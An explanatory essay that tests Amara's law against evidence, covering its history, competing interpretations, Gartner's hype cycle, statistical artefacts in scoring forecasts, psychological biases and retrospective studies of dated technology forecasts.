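# Do Technology Forecasts Err Early in the Short Run and Late in the Long Run?

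## The claim and the ways to read it

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Technologists quote it mostly as advice to discount the excitement around a new invention but not to dismiss the invention once the excitement fades. It also contains a factual claim about how forecasts go wrong. If forecasters expect near events too soon and distant events too late, anyone predicting when a future technology will arrive, including advanced artificial intelligence, should move near dates later and distant dates earlier. Whether past forecasts justify that correction depends first on what the saying means, and its wording can be read in several ways.

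Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer who for many years led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. His remark is usually worded as in Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008): people "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" yet "underestimate the effect in the long run". It is usually dated to 1978, but the evidence for that year is thin. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* gives the year without naming any speech or publication. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, a column for *The Times*, quotes a recollection by Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo expected the remark to have first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, but could point only to private research journals from the mid-1980s. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's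 law*, passed on an email in which Richard Dalton of the Institute for the Future already used that name and added that colleagues there disagreed about the exact wording. Several people who knew Amara attribute the remark to him, but no known document confirms the year or the exact words.

The idea predates the name "Amara's law". In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Bill Gates gave a version in 1996 that compared two years with ten, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations. Saffo thought vaguer forms went back to the early 1900s and credited Amara with stating the idea clearly and concisely and applying it to business forecasting. Saffo said Amara regarded it as a rule of thumb and felt uneasy about having a law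 named after him.

Ridley's column proposed that people expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years, too little over its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. This is a columnist's estimate with no dataset behind it, and it fits poorly with the older versions of the claim. If a forecaster places an event eight years away, Licklider's maxim implies that people already expect too little at that range, so the forecaster should choose an earlier date, while Ridley's estimate implies that they still expect too much, so the forecaster should choose a later one.

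### Scoring a single forecast

Suppose that in 2005 an engineer forecasts that robots will pick strawberries by 2015. (This example and all the dates that follow are invented.) The forecast's *horizon* is the number of years from when it is made to the date it names, here ten. Its *signed timing error* is the actual year minus the forecast year. A positive error means the event happened after the forecast date, so the forecast was too early and the engineer was optimistic about speed. A negative error means the event happened before the forecast date, so the forecast was too late.

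To calculate the error, a scorer has to decide what "robots will pick strawberries" means. Suppose a prototype clears a test row as fast as a human picker in 2013, but farmers take longer to buy the machines, and robots don't pick a tenth of the national crop until 2024. Then 2013 is the *capability date*, when a technology can first do a task under stated conditions, and 2024 is the *deployment date*, when a technology is in use at a stated scale. The engineer's forecast of 2015 was two years too late measured against the capability date (2013 − 2015 = −2) and nine years too early measured against the deployment date (2024 − 2015 = +9). A loosely worded prediction can therefore count for or against Amara's law depending on which date the scorer chooses afterwards.

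The scoring date also matters. A scorer who checks in 2020 finds an *unrealised forecast*, one whose event has not yet happened. Its exact timing error is still unknown, but the scorer knows that the forecast of 2015 was too early by more than five years. If the engineer had named 2035 instead, the scorer in 2020 would not even know whether the forecast was too early or too late.

### Three readings of the saying

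The simplest way to turn Amara's law into a claim about dates is to collect forecasts about many technologies and sort them by horizon. On this *horizon reading*, short-horizon forecasts are on average too early and long-horizon forecasts too late, so the average signed timing error starts positive and turns negative as the horizon grows. If long-horizon forecasts are also too early on average, forecasters are optimistic at every range and the long-run half of the saying is false. The short-run half is false if short-horizon errors average zero or less. A fair test has to fix the boundary between "short" and "long" before anyone looks at the errors. Popular versions put the crossover anywhere from a couple of years to fifteen, so someone who chooses it afterwards can often find one that fits.

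The saying can also describe a sequence of moods about a single technology. On the *disappointment reading*, forecasts made during the first wave of excitement are too early, and forecasts made after those early promises fail are too late. The strawberry engineer would fit this pattern by seeing almost no robots in the fields in 2017 and revising the forecast to 2035. With deployment in 2024, the revised forecast has an error of −11 years. A run of technologies for which even the forecasts made after the disappointment were too early would count against this reading. Technologies that never arrive would also count against it, because no forecast date for them can be too late.

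Most of Ridley's examples belong here. Electric lights, dynamos and motors were all available by 1885, but electricity did not transform factories until the early twentieth century. By 1814, a dozen years after Richard Trevithick's first steam locomotive, people had generally given up on the idea, just as George Stephenson was building the engines that would revive it. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by 2005 or so the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. These cases illustrate the pattern but are weak evidence for it, because Ridley picked technologies that eventually succeeded, and anyone who gave up on one of those was bound to look wrong. Krugman's prediction was also about the size of the internet's impact rather than when an invention would arrive.

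The horizon reading and the disappointment reading can give opposite advice. For a twenty-year forecast made at the height of enthusiasm for a new technology, the horizon reading suggests that the predicted date is too late, while the disappointment reading suggests that it is too early. The reverse is true for a two-year forecast made in the middle of a slump. Ridley's column mixes the two readings. Its fifteen-year crossover sounds like a claim about horizons, but the stories that support it are about moods.

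Amara's own wording refers only to a technology's "effect". On the *size reading*, people misjudge how large that effect will be, whatever they believe about its date. The economist Shane Greenstein takes the saying mainly in this sense in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, which he wrote for the magazine *IEEE Micro* in 2026. His leading example is digital music. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But the record industry had no suitable licences or payment models, and after some years of lawsuits and falling revenue, an observer could reasonably have concluded that digital music was overblown. Over the next two decades, streaming changed how companies produce, distribute and sell music, a much larger change than turning recordings into files.

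Testing the size reading requires forecasts that put a number on a technology's effect, such as sales, share of users or economic output, in a stated year. The reading fails if the short-run forecasts were at or below the actual figures, or if the long-run forecasts were at or above them. Without numbers, the reading is almost impossible to refute, because every important technology has some consequence that nobody foresaw, and a defender can always count that as an underestimate.

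A forecast that overestimates a technology's effect at a given date often also predicts that effect too early. Suppose the engineer had said in 2005 that robots would pick a tenth of the crop by 2015, and in 2015 they picked one per cent. The forecast overestimated the effect at that date. It was also nine years too early, because the robots' share reached a tenth in 2024. For any quantity that only rises, a forecast that is too high for its date is also too early, and vice versa. Dated forecasts of sales, costs or adoption can therefore serve as evidence on both questions. This does not apply to effects that the forecast never mentioned. An engineer who got the year of the strawberry robot exactly right might still have failed to foresee that cheap picking would move the farms to another country, and that omission would not affect a score for timing.

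### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of the disappointment reading is a curve from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on information technology. Its analyst Jackie Fenn published the curve in 1995, adapting a graph from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. According to Gerard, a critic of the curve, Fosdick argued that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick did not assume that usefulness would follow.

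Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out the five phases of the hype cycle. A breakthrough or public demonstration, the "technology trigger", attracts attention. Attention rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" while almost nobody has adopted the technology and the products, if any exist, work badly. After highly publicised failures, it falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It recovers along a "slope of enlightenment" as products improve and people gain real experience with them, then reaches a "plateau of productivity", which begins when roughly 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted the technology. Linden and Fenn estimated that the whole cycle takes five to eight years for an ordinary technology and a decade or two for a slow one. Gartner now describes three to five years as common and acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the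 way".

The curve plots expectations, so it bears on forecast dates only if people at the peak name dates that are too early and people in the trough name dates that are too late. Linden and Fenn claimed that most technologies follow the pattern, but they also listed special cases. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too few users, and "extinct" ones disappear before the plateau. Nearly any history can fit one of these categories, which makes the curve hard to disprove, but a researcher can still check the claim about "most" technologies by counting how many follow the pattern.

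Most researchers who have tested Gartner's hype cycle have found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a type of power plant that turns fuel into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's account with counts of news articles and search requests. Based on this comparison, they strongly criticised the method and called for a mathematical model behind the curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tried to give the curve a theoretical basis, acknowledged that researchers had had little success in verifying it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and reported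 inconsistencies there.

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old charts and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. The Economist extended his review in 2024 and produced the most direct count. Combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations, it found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without these swings. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, an estimated six in ten never recover.

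One claim on the other side is weak. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as having demonstrated that most of them go through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. The abstract of that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), instead describes six indexes, calculated from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017, that rank the technologies and pick out weak signals. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, so their placements cannot independently confirm that the curve exists. *Modeling Hype*, a conference abstract, reports a simulation in which media attention and slow adjustment of expectations produce an overshoot and a recovery. This shows that the pattern is possible, but not how common it is.

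The Economist's figures may count some technologies as failures only because they left Gartner's charts. Linden and Fenn noted that some technologies merge, split or disappear into other products. Even so, an estimate that six in ten did not recover does not support a rule that recovery follows disappointment. On that estimate, a person who stayed sceptical about every technology in the trough would have been right more often than wrong. A forecast made in the trough could have predicted success too late only for the other four in ten, and checking whether it did requires forecasts with dates.

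## Patterns that appear without bias, and the biases proposed to explain them

Dated forecasts alone do not settle the question, because the way they are sorted can make forecasters who lean towards neither optimism nor pessimism appear to follow Amara's law, or can hide a real pattern. Two invented examples show how.

### How noise produces the pattern

Suppose the true waits for a large set of inventions have a median of 16 years and a log-normal spread. Their logarithms then follow a bell curve, so waits under 8 years are as common as waits over 32. Each forecast is the true wait multiplied by a random factor. The factor is as likely to be above one as below it, and its logarithm has the same spread as the logarithms of the waits. For inventions that take ten years, half of the forecasts are too short and half are too long.

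When the forecasts are sorted by how many years ahead they look, the short ones are too early and the long ones too late, as the horizon reading of Amara's law predicts. The median wait is 8 years after forecasts of 4 years and 32 years after forecasts of 64 years.

A forecast of 4 years is two doublings below the median of 16. Usually this is partly because the true wait was short and partly because the random factor was small. Since the two vary equally, the best guess is that each accounts for one doubling, which puts the true wait at 8 years. Likewise, if the forecast is 64 years, two doublings above the median, the best guess for the true wait is 32 years.

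To derive the formula, write *t* for the logarithm of the true wait, *f* for the logarithm of the forecast and *m* for the logarithm of 16. If both bell curves have variance *s*², the probability of a particular *t* and *f* occurring together is proportional to exp(−[(*t* − *m*)² + (*f* − *t*)²] / 2*s*²). Once *f* is known, the most probable *t* is the one that makes the sum in square brackets smallest, which is *t* = (*m* + *f*) / 2. The possible values of *t* also form a bell curve, so this is their median too. Converting back from logarithms gives:

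median wait = √(16 × forecast)

For 4 years this is √64 = 8, and for 64 years it is √1024 = 32. If the waits and the random factor have different log variances, *V* and *N*, the forecast gets a weight of *V* / (*V* + *N*) and the typical wait gets the rest. If the random factor's standard deviation on the log scale is half that of the waits, the forecast's weight is 0.8, and the median wait is 5.3 years after a forecast of 4 years and 48.5 years after a forecast of 64. Better forecasts weaken the pattern, but some of it remains unless the forecasts have no random error.

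A person given a four-year forecast by this group should plan for eight. The forecasters could have corrected for this by shrinkage, moving each forecast part of the way towards the typical wait. Instead, they took their noisy estimates at face value. That mistake can produce the pattern without excitement or gloom, so finding the pattern in real data would not show that either had caused it.

### Why forecasts have to be sorted by stated horizon

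In the second example the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that when they forecast 8 years, the event arrives within 8 years half the time. Their forecasts have a median of 16 years and a log-normal spread, and each actual wait is the forecast multiplied by a random factor with the same log spread. This time the results are sorted by how long the events took, and the algebra is the same with wait and forecast swapped. Events that took 4 years had a median forecast of 8 years, and events that took 64 years had a median forecast of 32. Quick events seem to have been forecast too late and slow ones too early, which is the reverse of Amara's law, although these forecasts need no correction.

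| Forecasters | Median wait after a 4-year forecast | Median wait after a 64-year forecast | Median forecast for events that took 4 years | Median forecast for events that took 64 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 8 | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| Calibrated | 4 | 64 | 8 | 32 |

Sorting forecasts by actual wait makes the noisy forecasters look unbiased, even though their dates need correcting, and makes the calibrated forecasters look biased. Amara's law is a claim about what follows a short or a long forecast, so only sorting by stated horizon tests it. The stated horizon is also known when someone decides whether to adjust a forecast, while the actual wait is not.

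Statisticians have described the same problem in other kinds of forecasting. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of supermarket sales. A calibrated forecast for an item that might sell is always above zero, so the forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing that day. Tichy advises grouping forecasts by predicted value and comparing the forecasts in each group with the group's average outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts. Across all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

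The choice of grouping has also confused research on project overruns. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a comparison of 13 studies of whether large projects overrun more than small ones. All seven studies that measured size by actual time or cost found that larger projects were underestimated more. The studies that measured size by the prediction or budget found little or no such effect. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, concluded that the contrast is partly a statistical artefact and that observational studies give no reliable evidence of a bias related to size. Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter fixes the size of the task, for instance the number of sheets of paper to count. These experiments do find more underestimation for larger tasks, but they cover only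 small laboratory jobs, and technology forecasts can't be tested the same way because nobody can fix how long an invention will take to arrive.

Scorers also have to choose between mean and median errors. A wait cannot be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, so a few very long delays raise the mean error. Suppose calibrated forecasters give a median forecast of 20 years, and the actual wait falls between 10 and 40 years about two times in three. Half of the events arrive before the forecast date and half after it, so the median error is zero. But if the waits are log-normally distributed, their mean is about 25 years, and the mean signed timing error of about +5 years looks like optimism.

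### Events that have not happened yet

Sorting forecasts by stated horizon still gives misleading results if the scorer leaves out forecasts of events that have not yet happened, because this excludes the worst of the forecasts that were too early. Forecasts that were too late are still counted, since their error is known as soon as the event happens.

Suppose calibrated forecasters make predictions in 2000, with actual waits falling between half and twice the forecast about two times in three. In 2020, a scorer collects the events that have happened. Of the events forecast for 2010, about 84 per cent have happened, after a median wait of 8.7 years, so those forecasts look roughly a year too late. Of the events forecast for 2030, only about 28 per cent have happened, all at least ten years before their forecast date. The scorer would conclude that people expect distant events much too late,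 as the long-run half of Amara's law holds, but only because the 2020 cutoff excludes events that happen later.

The remedy is to score only forecasts whose dates have passed, and to count a forecast as too early if its event still hasn't happened. Researchers can then calculate the median error as long as more than half of the events have happened. Long-range forecasts take a long time to test this way. In 2026, a fair sample of thirty-year forecasts can include only those made in 1996 or earlier.

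### Missing sceptics and memorable mistakes

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, has suggested that technology predictions suffer from publication bias. People who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant don't predict when it will arrive, and people who expect a long wait are often too uncertain to give a date. If half of the experts on a technology expect it within ten years and the other half expect it much later but publish nothing, the published dates will probably be too early even if the experts as a group are well calibrated. This would produce the short-run half of Amara's law, and regrouping the published dates can't correct it. A survey could correct it by asking everyone in a field and accepting "never" as an answer.

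Customers and investors also select among forecasts. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of ten painters bidding for a job, each as likely to overestimate the time needed as to underestimate it. A client who hires the cheapest will usually pick someone who underestimated, and will come to believe that painters are optimists. Jørgensen (2013) applied the same reasoning to software contracts in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*. In typical cases with five to ten bidders, adding about 15 per cent to the time estimates may offset the effect. An investor who backs whichever company promises the earliest launch should expect similar disappointments. But the earliest promise is sometimes right. When researchers hired seven companies to build the same software, the one whose estimate was 18 per cent of the median proved the most competent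 and finished on time.

People remember forecasts selectively, which favours the other half of the saying, that forecasts err late in the long run. Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine is still quoted because the internet grew. Few people would repeat it if the internet had failed. A collection of famous mistakes will therefore contain many sceptics who were wrong and very few who were right. Fame is also a poor guide to skill, as Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite research showing that forecasters who successfully predict large changes are, on average, the least accurate.

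### The planning fallacy

Real biases may exist alongside these artefacts. The best-tested candidate for explaining why short-run forecasts are too early is the planning fallacy, a term psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It describes people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) report the main experiments in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, and the actual times averaged 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then. These averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so they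 understate the optimism, just as a sample of realised inventions does by leaving out those that have not arrived.

In a later study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the work made up 71 per cent of their thoughts, past experience 7 per cent and possible future problems 3 per cent. Another experiment had students recall how close to deadlines they usually finished. This reduced their average bias only when they also had to work out how that experience applied to the current task. The bias then fell from 1.3 days to 0.1, but the typical error was no smaller, because students now overestimated about as often as they underestimated.

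The bias depends on who is forecasting. Other students who predicted when these participants would finish gave dates that were too late, by an average of 1.7 days. If the same holds for inventions, founders and engineers will give dates that are too early for their own products, while outsiders will be more cautious.

The planning fallacy does not explain the long-run half of Amara's law, because it does not lead people to expect events too late. The effect may also be modest. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency towards optimism across the tasks and projects in their review, although software projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20 per cent. With an overrun of that size, something forecast to take ten years would take twelve. It is unknown how far results from assignments and software projects apply to inventions that depend on unsolved problems.

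### Rewards for promising early dates

People may also name early dates because they gain from doing so. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, some participants could earn money by being among the fastest at folding paper figures. They predicted shorter times than an unpaid group but took about as long. Their optimism seems sincere, because the reward was for speed and a low prediction earned nothing by itself.

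Deliberate understatement is harder to prove. A review of 31 large Norwegian road projects found that final costs matched, on average, the budgets set when work began, but were 53 per cent higher than the earlier estimates parliament saw when deciding whether to build. The estimates were lower when approval was at stake, which is consistent with deception but also with planners honestly knowing less at an early stage. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen accept that planners sometimes lie, but consider it poorly documented that deception is the main cause of low time predictions.

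Incentives would explain why short-run forecasts are too early when they come from companies that need funding, customers or staff. Incentives can also make forecasts too late. Restaurant waiters, for example, exaggerate waiting times because customers get angry when a table is late. Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily make their forecasts better. In one study, participants who earned up to four dollars for a close prediction gave longer and less accurate estimates than those who earned nothing.

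### Underestimating exponential growth

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth may explain why long-run forecasts err late. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* gives the example of an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. The correct continuation for 1980 is 22,026, but adding the last yearly increase of 93 each year gives only 613. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, the bias appears even among people with advanced mathematical training.

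Laboratory subjects allow for some acceleration, but far too little. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* summarises earlier experiments in which people's answers fitted exponential growth with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. At exactly a fifth, the forecast for 1980 would be about 400. The forecast for 1976 would also be too low, at about 180 instead of 403. A person who extrapolates like this underestimates growth from the first year onwards, so the bias does not support the claim that forecasts err early in the short run.

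One experiment did find overestimates followed by underestimates. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. But the participants were estimating past figures without knowing the starting one. If a forecaster knows today's figure and extends the current trend in a straight line, the forecast stays below an exponential curve throughout. To overestimate at first, the forecaster must start with too steep a line, perhaps by picturing a large change twenty years away and assuming it will arrive in equal yearly steps.

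The most important result for a claim about dates comes from Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They gave 459 students in Switzerland a hypothetical epidemic that began with 974 cases and grew by 26 per cent a day. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days. The answer is about a million, but their median reply was 15,000, and 90 per cent answered too low. Others had to estimate how long it would take to reach a million cases. Their median reply was 30 days, which is correct. Growth slow enough to give 15,000 cases after 30 days would take about 76 days to reach a million, so the two sets of answers are inconsistent.

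People can therefore badly underestimate how large something will become while correctly judging when it will reach a given size. Exponential growth bias supports the long-run half of the claim fairly well if the claim is about size, but much less well if it is about timing. The students also knew the growth rate, which technology forecasters do not, and use of a new product does not grow exponentially forever, because adoption slows as the market fills.

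### Economic frictions

Greenstein attributes both halves of the pattern to technologists' habit of thinking about the invention and neglecting the economy that has to absorb it. In the short run, they overlook the frictions that a product faces even after it works in the laboratory, such as purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and resistance from people with established routines. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, won over dentists only after learning that they most valued a coloured overlay they could show to patients, many of whom leave with a diagnosis and never have the cavity filled. In digital music, AAC, a later format than MP3, came with pooled patents and standard licensing terms, which helped make it a suitable basis for Apple's iPod and iTunes.

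Greenstein argues that when technologists forecast the long run, they overlook how adaptations build on one another. After 1995, hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet, copied what worked and built new businesses on later infrastructure such as broadband. No single person knew enough to foresee the result.

Greenstein's explanation covers both halves of the pattern, but it rests on examples of technologies that succeeded. For the long run, Greenstein thinks nobody can forecast the size and nature of a technology's effects in detail, but this doesn't explain why long-range dates should be too late. The short-run explanation can be tested. If frictions are the main reason forecasts are too early, forecasts of deployment dates should be too early by more than forecasts of capability dates for the same technology, because frictions such as purchasing approval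 delay deployment but not prototypes.

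## Scored databases of dated technology forecasts

The most direct tests of Amara's law take a large set of old forecasts and compare each forecast date with the date of the event. The Tauri Group, a consultancy, did this for the US Department of Defense in 2011 and 2012. Its space and technology arm, later renamed Bryce Space and Technology, then scored a set of long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) reports the results of this second project. In both projects, the analysts concluded that forecasters dated events too early about as often as too late. The 2018 conclusion excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts, because analysts calculated timing errors only for events that had happened by the time of scoring.

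### The Department of Defense studies

The department's research office wanted a baseline against which to judge new forecasting methods. The first project scored about 300 forecasts. For the 2012 extension, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, analysts searched 300 documents from universities, companies, government and other public sources and extracted 2,279 forecasts. They considered 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, meaning that each named a technology, an event and a time frame. They could establish what had happened for 1,055 of those, about half.

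*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and the horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-horizon forecasts did better than long-horizon ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, though the reason was not clear from the data. The study also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

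It is unclear how many forecasts that observation covers. Mullins, who worked on all three projects, says the article came out of the 2011 project, which would mean about 300 forecasts. Open Philanthropy treats the 2012 report as the fuller account of the article's study, which would mean more than 1,000.

Even with the larger number, an overall balance between early and late errors does not test the horizon reading of Amara's law. If 500 short-range forecasts were each two years too early and 500 long-range forecasts were each two years too late, the errors would balance even though Amara's law was exactly right. A test needs the signed error for short, medium and long horizons separately, and the article's summary of results gives only the overall balance. The finding that short-range forecasts were more accurate doesn't show whether the errors at each horizon tended to be early or late.

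### Which forecasts the 2018 study used

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents for the 2018 study. One turned out to quote other people's forecasts, which left 16. They include a 1964 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, collected experts' predictions; Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000*; *The Limits to Growth*; two NASA forecasts of space technology; and several United Nations projections. Muehlhauser required authors who were trying to predict what was likely rather than sketch possible futures, and who looked at least ten years ahead. He also preferred documents that showed substantial effort, were written for a demanding audience and acknowledged how hard long-range forecasting is.

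These criteria limit what the study can show about Amara's law. Careful reports for governments are unlikely to reflect the excitement that supposedly makes short-run forecasts too early. More importantly, the study has no short-run forecasts, so it can test only the claim that long-run forecasts are too late.

Technology is also the subject of only 128 of the 435 forecasts that the analysts verified. Another 135 concern population, 91 the economy, and the rest energy, natural resources and the environment. The analysts had extracted 769 forecasts and considered 761 of them assessable, but they lacked the time or good enough evidence to verify the other assessable forecasts. They normally looked for two independent sources on each outcome, and they recorded that 41 per cent of the verified forecasts had needed a moderate or large amount of interpretation.

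### The 30 per cent rule

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters gave a range of years, the event had to happen within that range.

By this measure, 34 per cent of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33 per cent of forecasts for 11 to 20 years ahead and 37 per cent of longer-range ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mullins concluded that forecasts for one time frame were no more accurate than those for another.

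However, the rule makes long forecasts easier to get right. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven calendar years, counting the forecast year itself, while a thirty-year forecast has a window of 19. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 32 per cent at thirty, assuming that an event was equally likely in any of 59 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guessing. For horizons from 21 to 36 years, the success rate of a guess rises from 23 to 38 per cent, so a result of 37 per cent may be little better than chance. The 59-year span is somewhat arbitrary, since it is the longest forecast plus the largest error that the analysts kept. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess baseline convincing in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

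Errors measured in years seem to grow with the forecast horizon. An appendix compares the average size of the errors, ignoring direction, across three time frames. Forecasts in the shortest time frame missed by about 3.3 years less than those in the longest, but the uncertainty range included no difference. Success rates and unsigned errors cannot show whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

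### Signed errors by method

Mullins first removed 12 of the 435 verified forecasts because their errors exceeded 23 years. Mullins could calculate the signed timing error, as defined earlier, for only 236 of the remaining 423, using the midpoint where forecasters gave a range.

The table shows the five methods with the most forecasts. "Expert sourcing" means asking specialists for their judgement. "Scenarios" covers imagined futures and gaming exercises. The last two columns describe only the forecasts that received a timing error.

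| Method | Forecasts | With a timing error | Without one | Mean signed error (years) | Median signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 19 | 39 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | 64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Models | 107 | 63 | 44 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 11 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 26 | +0.6 | +1.75 |

Two smaller groups add 15 forecasts, 13 of which have a recorded error. (The published counts by method add up to 422, one short of the stated total.) Weighting each method's mean error by its number of realised events gives an overall mean of −1.0 years, so the forecasts were slightly too late on average. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error is about half a year, and the mean is barely distinguishable from zero. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasts come from the same few documents,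 so their errors would be correlated.

Only the expert-sourced forecasts show a large error, at 6.3 years too late. Nearly all of them come from the 1964 RAND study, so the figure describes one group of experts rather than experts in general. Earlier research by Fye and colleagues found that expert sourcing produced the most forecasts whose events had happened, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In the 2018 data, however, only a third of the expert-sourced forecasts were for events that had happened. The RAND experts looked unusually far ahead. About a quarter of their forecasts had horizons of more than 35 years, and all of those failed the 30 per cent rule.

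Mullins also plotted the signed errors against the horizon. The points lie about evenly above and below zero, with no visible trend. If Amara's law held over this range, they would fall further below zero as the horizon grew. This plot is the main basis for the statement that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late.

### The twelve outliers

Of the 12 forecasts the analysts removed, nine were too late and three too early. The nine late forecasts had horizons of 20 to 36 years, whereas two of the three early ones had horizons of only about 12 years. At first sight, the removed forecasts fit Amara's law rather well.

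Five of the nine, however, concern events that had already happened when the forecast was made. For example, in 1964 the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would be using a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The analysts matched this to the bazooka, which armies had used since 1942, and recorded an error of 42 years. The experts presumably had some other weapon in mind, since a 1964 forecast for 1984 can be at most 20 years too late if the event has not yet happened.

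Restoring all 12 outliers moves the mean error from −1.0 to −1.8 years. Leaving out the five impossible cases and restoring only the seven whose events came after the forecast moves it to −1.1, so removing those seven made little difference to the average.

Mullins mentions that the plot's trend line slopes slightly upward and attributes this to the outliers. An upward slope would mean that errors shift towards too early as horizons lengthen, contrary to Amara's law. But the outliers as listed would tilt the line downward. Either something else causes the slope or the plot reverses the sign of the errors, and in both cases the line is weak evidence about the effect of horizon.

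### Forecasts that were not about timing

Muehlhauser found a more basic problem after the study was finished. The analysts had read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, although many forecasters had claimed something else.

In 1975, for example, NASA forecast that its deep-space stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the analysts scored the forecast as 13 years too late. But NASA may have meant only that the stations would still have them in 1985. Scoring a description of a future state as a prediction of when that state will first appear can make a correct description look too late, but not too early.

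Some of the examples that Open Philanthropy criticises are still useful for testing timing. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 in employment at 55.2 per cent in 1990. The actual share was 58.5 per cent, and it had reached 55 per cent by 1985. Muehlhauser reasonably considers the forecast nearly correct for 1990. But because the share was rising, the forecast was about five years too late as well as too low.

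Other forecasts were right and received an error of zero, though they did not predict when anything would happen. Muehlhauser cites one forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 and another that the world's population that year would be below seven billion. Many forecasts like these received a zero, which helps to explain why three of the five medians in the table are exactly zero. Mullins states that the data contain no negative forecasts, which the fusion example contradicts.

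The error recorded for a dated forecast can say little about the forecaster's skill at timing. NASA predicted in 1975 that its missions would return more data from space between 1975 and 2000 than they had in 1974. The analysts took the midpoint, 1987.5, as the forecast date, dated the increase to 1988 and recorded an error of half a year. The volume of data must have passed its 1974 level long before 1988, so the half-year error reflects the choice of midpoint and the year of the evidence.

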